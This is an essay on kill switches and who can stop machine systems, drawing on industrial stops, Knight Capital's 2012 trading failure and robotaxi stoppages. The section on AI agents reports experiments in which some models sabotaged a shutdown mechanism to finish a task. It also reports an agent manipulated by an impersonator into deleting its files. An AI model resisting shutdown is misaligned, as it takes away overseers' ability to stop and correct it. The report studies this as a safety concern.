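# Kill switches: who can shut down machine systems, and what happens when no one can

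## What it takes to stop a machine

A kill switch is any technical means of halting a machine system quickly and on purpose. The red button beside an escalator is one, but a kill switch need not be a physical switch. A manufacturer may immobilise a vehicle by sending it a command over a network from outside the owner's premises (remote disabling), and a cloud company may close the account on which a customer's software runs. The term comes from factories, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that politicians now apply it to AI systems that cannot be shut off at a single point.

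A stop includes the decision to halt a machine, the technical action that carries it out, and a check that the machine has really halted, so having a kill switch is not enough. The person with shutdown authority, the recognised right to order a stop, may be unable to carry it out. For example, a regulator may order a company to switch off a product that only the company's engineers can reach. The halted machine must also end up in a safe state, in which it does no further harm. Its work usually needs a fallback, meaning people, procedures or older systems that take over. People depend on a machine when no fallback can do its work acceptably.

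The safe state is easy to overlook. Law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts a Canadian case in *The Law of Stop*, his study of how legal systems halt dangerous technology. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Quebec for the night. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No engine was then running to supply the air brakes. They lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train rolled towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed, burned and killed forty-seven people.

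### Stop categories

Sometimes, then, power is what keeps a machine safe. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts it at once. The machine coasts to rest, or a mechanical brake grips it.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, using power to do so, and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on, so that a lifting arm, say, can go on holding its load.

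An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, since a machine that still has power may move again.

A category 0 stop suits a simple bench saw because, once the motor is off, the only energy left to release is a few seconds of blade momentum. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power without regard to that may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. The plant needs something closer to a category 1 stop, carried out in many steps in a fixed order. Operators respond to alarms first. If they fail, a separate layer of sensors, logic and valves takes the plant to a safe state once a reading crosses a set threshold. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Engineers commonly design the automatic layer so that losing power or signal also moves the process towards a safe state.

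Safety controllers run on software, which attackers can reach. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. Perez notes that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that lawmakers who ask for a "stop button" need an institution rather than a device, and that the institution has to settle four questions.

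A system's "technical affordances" are the points at which it can be halted, how quickly it can be halted, and what collateral damage that would cause. Law has limited influence over them. For example, physics determines how far a train travels before it stops at a given speed, so legislators can only impose speed limits and spacing that leave enough room.

American workplace law limits who can stop a machine when others object. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a plant cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order.

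Regulators looking at the same accidents can take different lengths of time to decide that they have enough evidence to stop a machine. After the second of two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, the Chinese regulator grounded the aircraft on the 11th, the European one on the 12th and the American one on the 13th. None of them waited for investigators to establish the cause.

California rewrote its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, but the power to order one belongs to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, so an employee who smells gas may not have the authority to shut the unit down.

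In practice the questions about evidence and knowledge are hard to separate, since an alarm is evidence only to someone who can interpret it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms. The staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

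### The escalator at Davis station

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stopping, and the simplest is stopping an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer, though it can still go badly wrong.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, lost his footing near the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, just outside Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance video in which McCluskey struggles to unzip his coat as the fabric tightens around his neck, then collapses. More than a dozen commuters walked past without pressing the marked stop button. According to the press reports Perez cites, they used the staircase alongside, and two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on.

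The first call for help came after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, or after about 20 in the account that Perez follows. Staff of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) responded to the call, and one of them stopped the escalator at 5:21. The first responder to check McCluskey found no pulse. Emergency crews revived him, but he never came out of the coma and died on 9 March.

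By the four questions, this should have been an easy case. The escalator had a button, the public had permission to use it, and nobody needed training to see that a man was choking. It is less clear why more than twenty minutes went by. Riders may have missed the button, doubted that they were allowed to touch it, or assumed that someone else would act. The MBTA seems to have decided that ignorance was the most likely cause, or at least the one it could address. It announced that anyone may press the red button in an emergency and ran a campaign to publicize this.

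On 31 July the same escalator trapped another rider. This time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an incident in June in which passers-by also acted after loose clothing trapped someone, who was unhurt. The campaign and the news coverage of McCluskey's death may both have helped. Someone just ahead on the same escalator is also better placed to help than someone on the next staircase. Three incidents are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

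Advertising an escalator's emergency stop button is also risky, because the abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Operators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. Washington's transit authority long avoided publicizing its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London lets anyone press the button but fines people who do so without reasonable cause.

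### Plants, railways and AI agents

The process plant is the second of Perez's kinds. Stopping one takes training. Engineers set the shutdown thresholds in advance, and qualified operators carry out the sequence.

The difficulty in stopping a train is coordination, because a halted train becomes an obstacle to the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the rear guard of a stalled train had to go at least three-quarters of a mile back down the line and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go on with caution, and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Railways now use radio and track circuits for most of this.

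Passengers on a modern train can't always stop it by pulling the alarm handle. If they pull it at a platform, the brakes come on. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may well carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw no response, about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that anyone had heard them.

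The remaining kind is the AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. When asked to send an email, the AI model produces only a request. A conventional program around the model carries out the request using credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let a program use an account or service. An operator can therefore halt the agent by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. A full stop may have to proceed layer by layer, since tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent continue until someone stops them too.

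Perez also points out that the developer of the model, the business that deploys it and the company that supplies the computers can each stop only part of the system, and that the agent may work around the halt. He cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He acknowledges that these tests were contrived, and in a benchmark of ordinary, benign situations the comparable figure was about 16%. Agents can also shut down when they should not. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

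The claim that nobody can stop the whole system fits an agent assembled from several companies' parts, but is weaker when one company runs a model on computers it controls.

### How a hosted model runs

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk. To use them, an operator loads them into the memory of servers with specialised chips, which run the model to produce output. This process is called inference. In a language model, the servers turn the user's text into numbers and combine these with the weights to calculate how likely each possible next fragment of text is. They pick one, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. A popular model runs on many servers at once, with a full copy of the weights on each server or group of servers.

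A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. People use it over a network and never receive the weights. Their requests arrive through an app or a customer's own software. The operator checks the account, may filter the request, passes it to an available server and returns the output.

The operator can close one account, refuse a whole class of users if it can identify them, or take the model off every server, which stops the model answering anyone. Cutting the power to one building may achieve much less, because the work can move elsewhere. The Indian Express notes that AI systems are spread over many data centres and that backup systems preserve their workloads in an outage. Even if the operator withdraws the service completely, the weights normally remain in storage, so it can start the service again later.

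A model is harder to shut down once someone else has a copy. Running it takes only the weights, suitable chips and some ordinary software, not the developer's servers. If a developer has published the weights for download, or a thief has taken them, others can keep running their copies even after the developer deletes the original and switches off every machine it owns. The practical limit is computing power. The largest models need many expensive chips, so far more people could store one than could run it.

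### How the ability to stop is lost

People can lose the ability to stop a machine in four ways, and one is enough.

There may be no working way to stop a machine, as when a copy of a model's weights is on a stranger's servers. Perez imagines a household example, in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child, who could turn the knob on an ordinary oven but has no account to control this one.

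Someone may be able to halt a system even though nobody has a clear right to order it, or several parties claim that right and disagree. Perez's review of AI incidents, most of which ended without the system being stopped, suggests that a recognised authority is usually what is missing when the harm is informational or economic, as with deepfakes and fraud.

A shutdown can also fail because no one knows when or how to stop the machine. The operators at La Porte misread their alarms. Davis station is probably another example, if the riders did not know about the button or their right to use it, though the video would look the same if they were unwilling to get involved. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and problems can arise at each stage. Sensors may lag or report too coarsely, decision-makers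 may freeze, and even a correct intervention can come at the wrong moment.

Finally, stopping a machine may do too much harm. Perez includes this harm in his question about technical means, but it should be considered separately because a better switch would not reduce it. In another of his scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other supply. The loss of water, at least, is realistic. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. If the machine itself keeps the water running, the people in charge may decide to leave it on even when it is faulty. That choice gets harder to avoid as the staff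 who once did the work by hand retire and nobody maintains the older equipment.

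## Knight Capital in 2012: 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading system

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American firm that traded shares for its customers and for itself, had the access and authority to switch off their faulty trading software. They took about 45 minutes to do it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

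Knight's trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") from elsewhere in Knight's software and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues, depending on how many shares were available there. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. Such a router needs a running count of the shares traded, or it will keep sending orders after the customer's order is complete.

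### The missed server

Power Peg, an old function in the router, originally used a count to detect when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe as long as every server had the new code. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The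 flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

Some of the programme's orders were for trading before the market opened, and these produced the first sign of trouble. From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who understood them would have had almost 90 minutes to fix the fault before it cost Knight any money. Even someone who read them might have missed the problem, though, because Power Peg had been out of use for nine years and the word "disabled" could easily seem reassuring.

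When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending out child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router, SMARS. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

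Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own (a short position) and would have to buy them back at the later market price. Its orders also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

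### The repair that spread the fault

Senior staff noticed something wrong as soon as the market opened. Large positions were building up in an account where Knight temporarily held trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. In heavy trading it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

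Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, though undoing the latest change is a reasonable first guess when software fails on launch day. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

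The team could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the whole router from the market, without knowing which server was at fault. A repair would work only if the diagnosis was right. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an engineer who disconnected the router would have had to justify delaying customers' orders because of a growing position that nobody could explain.

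Knight had a smaller accident of this kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not look more widely at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

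Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

Knight probably lost money faster in the later minutes than in the early ones, because the failed repair spread the fault to more servers partway through and a large holding is harder to sell than a small one without pushing the price down. If so, stopping after five minutes would have saved even more.

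Software could have stopped the trading in far less than 45 minutes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up. By the end, its unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At an even rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. But the trading continued because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight knew how to build such a control, since certain strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

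The accident left Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, the Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped to rescue Knight and later merged with it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, which is what the company lost, on average, in about 70 seconds of the faulty trading.

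### Automatic limits in the United States

American rules already required the kind of control that Knight lacked. The SEC's market access rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. Their controls must reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital threshold
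- orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker sets these limits in advance, and its software automatically refuses any order that breaches them. The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot give control of them to the customer whose orders they restrict. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

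The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and it was fully in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before the accident. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In its review, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212. When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

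The SEC is considering a change that would leave these thresholds for capital, price, size and duplicates as they are. *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (SEC, 2026), published in June, proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, a separate rule meant to prevent trades at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The change would also remove the market access rule's exemption for some brokers who route orders to comply with the trade-through rule. The proposal was still pending in late October 2026, when a senior SEC official expected the trade-through rule to end in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026).

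### Kill functionality in Europe

European rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a way to stop trading deliberately. Under Article 12 of the EU's technical standards for these firms, each must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue where it trades. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff could have used that ability when trying to work out where their positions came from.

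The firm itself decides when to use its kill functionality. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), it may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button that controls every system, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

A kill function might not have helped Knight much. It cancels orders a firm has already sent, but a router like SMARS would keep sending new ones until someone disconnected it. Someone also has to decide to use the function, and Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault. An automatic limit would have suited this accident better because it does not depend on anyone understanding what has gone wrong.

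Article 5 of the same standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), as published in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also requires firms to set out how they will develop and test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. Testing only the new code would not have prevented the accident, because that code worked. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it.

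The FCA's text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from deleting them itself, if the order book (the list of orders waiting to trade) contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue's operator or the regulator has ordered a suspension. People outside a firm can therefore cancel its waiting orders when it has lost control of its systems. The provision on duplicates still would not have applied to any of Knight's orders that traded immediately, because they would not have been waiting in the book.

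The EU's Article 12 took effect on 3 January 2018, and that version has no known changes, according to Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

### The risk of stopping abruptly

Critics of abrupt halts point out that cancelling orders does not undo trades. If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have had about $740 million in unwanted positions, again assuming an even rate, and it would have gained or lost money with every price change until it had closed them. A halt can also stop a firm halfway through a pair of trades, after it has bought one stock but before it has sold another to offset the risk. And if a large firm withdraws all its orders at once, other investors may have far fewer people to trade with, and prices may jump.

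The rules deal with this mainly by allowing a firm to stop only part of its trading. The market access rule blocks only the orders that breach a limit. ESMA expects firms with a single top-level button to have procedures for using it gradually, to limit the risk of disorderly markets. Disconnecting SMARS would have removed a system that usually handled about 1% of US share trading or slightly more, rather than all of Knight's 10%. The kill functionality rules also don't require a firm to sell its positions immediately, so it can stop sending orders at once and reduce its holdings over the following hours or days. This is closer to a category 1 stop than to cutting the power.

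The risk of disturbing the market was a weak reason for Knight to wait, because its router was already disturbing the market and every minute of delay added to the positions the firm would later have to close. That risk is a stronger objection to shutting down during a general fall in prices, when many firms may reach their limits together and withdraw just as sellers most need buyers. Each firm's limits and kill function cover only its own orders, so they cannot prevent a simultaneous withdrawal.

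Circuit breakers are meant for that situation, since they pause or restrict trading for everyone at a venue. ESMA issued draft standards on them in April 2025 (Mondo Visione, *ESMA Delivers Rules On The Single Volume Cap*, 2025). The draft would require EU venues to have trading halts, price collars (limits on the prices at which shares can trade) or other mechanisms, according to *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

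## Robotaxis: when a stopped vehicle is still dangerous

Unlike a disconnected trading router, a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, still takes up part of the road after it stops, and it may have passengers inside. When it can't continue a trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. This is the car's version of a safe state, in which it is stationary, stable and as unlikely to cause a crash as the circumstances allow. The risk of a crash depends on where the car stops. A parking bay is better than a traffic lane, but if a sensor has failed, stopping in the lane may be safer than driving on to look for a bay.

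The car's own software can start a stop at any moment. Staff in the operator's control room can send instructions over the mobile network to one car or to the whole fleet. A regulator can suspend the operator's permit, but the suspension doesn't physically stop any cars and relies on the operator to comply.

In a milder kind of stop, the car waits for advice. When the software is unsure how to proceed, the car asks a person in a remote office for help and may stand where it is until someone answers. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, these staff make suggestions to the software but do not drive the car, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

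### The Cruise car that stopped and moved again

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, the software was designed to respond to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

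The car was right to stop the first time, and the harm came when it tried to reach a better stopping place after misreading the scene. Pulling over might have been sensible after a sideswipe, but Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash, found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was and had misidentified the part of the car that hit her. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the software was also wrong about the car's own position.

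Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to see whether this could happen again, while its driverless cars stayed on the road with the same software. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On 26 October it paused its entire driverless fleet. Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and said that a car with the corrected version would have stayed still.

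By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permit. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) attributes the suspension to the accident. The regulator had relied heavily on Cruise for evidence. In early communications with some regulators, the company said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, Fortune (2024) reported. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later found that at meetings on 3 October staff had played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but had not mentioned it aloud. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the evidence did not establish that they meant to mislead anyone. An official who missed the relevant seconds of the video could still have left the meeting believing that the car had stopped and not moved again.

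### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The power went out in about a third of San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, after a fire at a substation. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) gives the start time as about 1:09 p.m. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars began to stall at junctions.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller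 outages.

Data that Waymo gave to the state show 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's entire Bay Area fleet at a little over 800 cars. If so, many cars must have stalled more than once, and accounts that turn the stoppages into more than 1,500 stalled cars cannot be right.

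KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about 43 cars per operator. That can be enough when cars have problems at different times and for unrelated reasons, but a blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. Waymo told city supervisors that it could add operators to meet demand, but would not say how many it had added for emergencies.

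The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. The surge in requests from the cars had also slowed the staff answering that line.

A little after 7 p.m., almost six hours after the power failed, Waymo announced that it was suspending service, Mission Local (2025) reported. The company wrote that it had acted as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called one of Waymo's chief executives to ask for the cars' immediate removal, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*. He could not reach the company at first, and it halted service after he wrote to its co-chief executive, according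 to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The mayor had to ask because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Most passengers completed their trips first, the company told Fortune (2025). This resembled a controlled, category 1 stop, but it worked only for cars that could still move. Waymo counted 62 cars that its staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two more that first responders moved. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before the next could leave. Coordinating this is hard if remote operators handle each car separately.

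Waymo restored the service on Sunday afternoon. It has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation, revised its emergency procedures and improved its staffing for large incidents. Fewer requests for human checks should mean fewer stalled cars, but the software then makes more of these decisions alone. Remote operators also make mistakes. Blasting News describes a case in which one told a Waymo to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

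In July 2026, Waymo cars sat in traffic after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. Some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road, and staff and firefighters needed several hours to get them out, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). Better handling of dark traffic lights did not help, and remote instructions cannot move a car with a flat battery.

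### More than 100 cars stall in Wuhan

The best-documented mass stoppage of 2026 happened in Wuhan, in central China, on 31 March. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers waited for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

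*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one of those passengers, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as in progress, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Police said that nobody was hurt, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

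Police suspected a system failure, and Baidu has not published a cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system, because the driving software was unlikely to have failed in so many of them at once. An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) suspected that an unexpected event had triggered an automatic safety check. Both could be true, because a car may be designed to stop when it loses its connection. A lost connection would also explain why the control room could not order the cars to move.

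Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over. But in San Francisco, the Cruise car injured the woman underneath it by pulling over. Designers therefore can't rely on a fixed rule to stay put or to pull over, because the right choice depends on the car's sensors correctly detecting what is around and under it. When a whole fleet has to stop, each car also needs somewhere to go, a working connection and, if those fail, a person who can come and move it. Operators have to arrange all of this in advance, because tow trucks can't get through once a hundred cars are blocking the roads.

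### Software, control room and regulator

The car's software is by far the fastest of the three at stopping a vehicle. It needs no network or permission, but it relies only on that car's sensors. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so an unusual event can stop many of them at once without anyone ordering a fleet-wide halt.

Control room staff can see that dozens of cars have stalled and send the rest home. In San Francisco in December, Waymo took hours to do so, and the staff who could have helped were busy handling requests from the cars. An operator also loses money and goodwill when it suspends a service, which gives it a reason to wait for the problem to pass. Waiting was also defensible in this case, because the cars were getting through most of the junctions where the traffic lights were out.

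Regulators are even slower, and permits are a poor tool for an emergency that lasts one evening. Permits are more useful for keeping cars off the road until someone has found the fault. After the Wuhan stoppage, Apollo Go suspended its service across the city. The Chinese authorities then stopped issuing new permits nationally, so companies could not add cars or expand to new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

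The authorities completed a safety review of the industry in late June and began issuing permits again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go reopened in some outlying districts of Wuhan by early August, after about four months. FintecDaily noted that the company still had not disclosed what it had fixed. Without that information, other operators can't check their own systems for the same fault, and the public has to trust that the review found it.

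In August the Chinese government also published a mandatory safety standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

A regulator can restrict a robotaxi service without suspending all of it. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, California's DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or keep it off the road in certain weather (SFist, 2026, *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1*). In November the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Such a ban removes the cars from the roads where stopping in a lane is most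 dangerous, while letting the public keep using the service elsewhere.

### Police and firefighters at the scene

The people who most urgently need a robotaxi to move are often police officers or firefighters. The car has usually already stopped in their way, so they need a way to move it rather than a kill switch. San Francisco firefighters can phone Waymo to have a remote operator move the car. The fire department's deputy chief of operations, Patrick Rabbitt, told supervisors that firefighters can't always get through, and that the operator sometimes can't move the car either. Firefighters then have to move it themselves. In Austin, police officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it contacts support, according to GSMinfo.

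California's new rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, maintain a two-way voice link and give first responders access to a manual override, according to Automotive Fleet. Local emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide from the law firm Covington. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car that is waiting for remote advice or boxed in by other robotaxis may still be there much later.

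Another state law, SB 1246, allows local penalties when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, with fines of up to $10,000, and requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay in December would have qualified for penalties if a single car caused it. Many other delays would be too short to qualify, since Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average time needed to resolve a robotaxi delay at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo.

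## Tractors, trains and buses that can be disabled from afar

Waymo itself ran the cars it called back to their depots, but makers of tractors, trains and buses sometimes keep the ability to stop machines they have already sold. This can help an owner after a theft, but some owners have learned of it only when a machine would not start.

### How a remote lock works

Remote disabling depends on a network connection, usually a mobile modem with its own SIM card. Staff at the manufacturer or dealer can use this connection to read fault codes, install new software (an over-the-air update) or send commands. Before acting on a message, the machine should check that the sender is authorised. It usually does this by verifying a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The command then goes to a controller, one of the small computers that run the engine, battery or brakes.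 The controller keeps the motor from starting until an authorised person sends an unlock command.

Engineers design a lock of this kind to disable the machine. An update channel has a different purpose, but anyone who can replace a controller's software can also install software that keeps the machine from starting. An owner worried about these dangers can, at least in principle, have engineers search the machine for a lock, but they can't search for a harmful update that nobody has written yet.

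### Farm machines stolen from Melitopol

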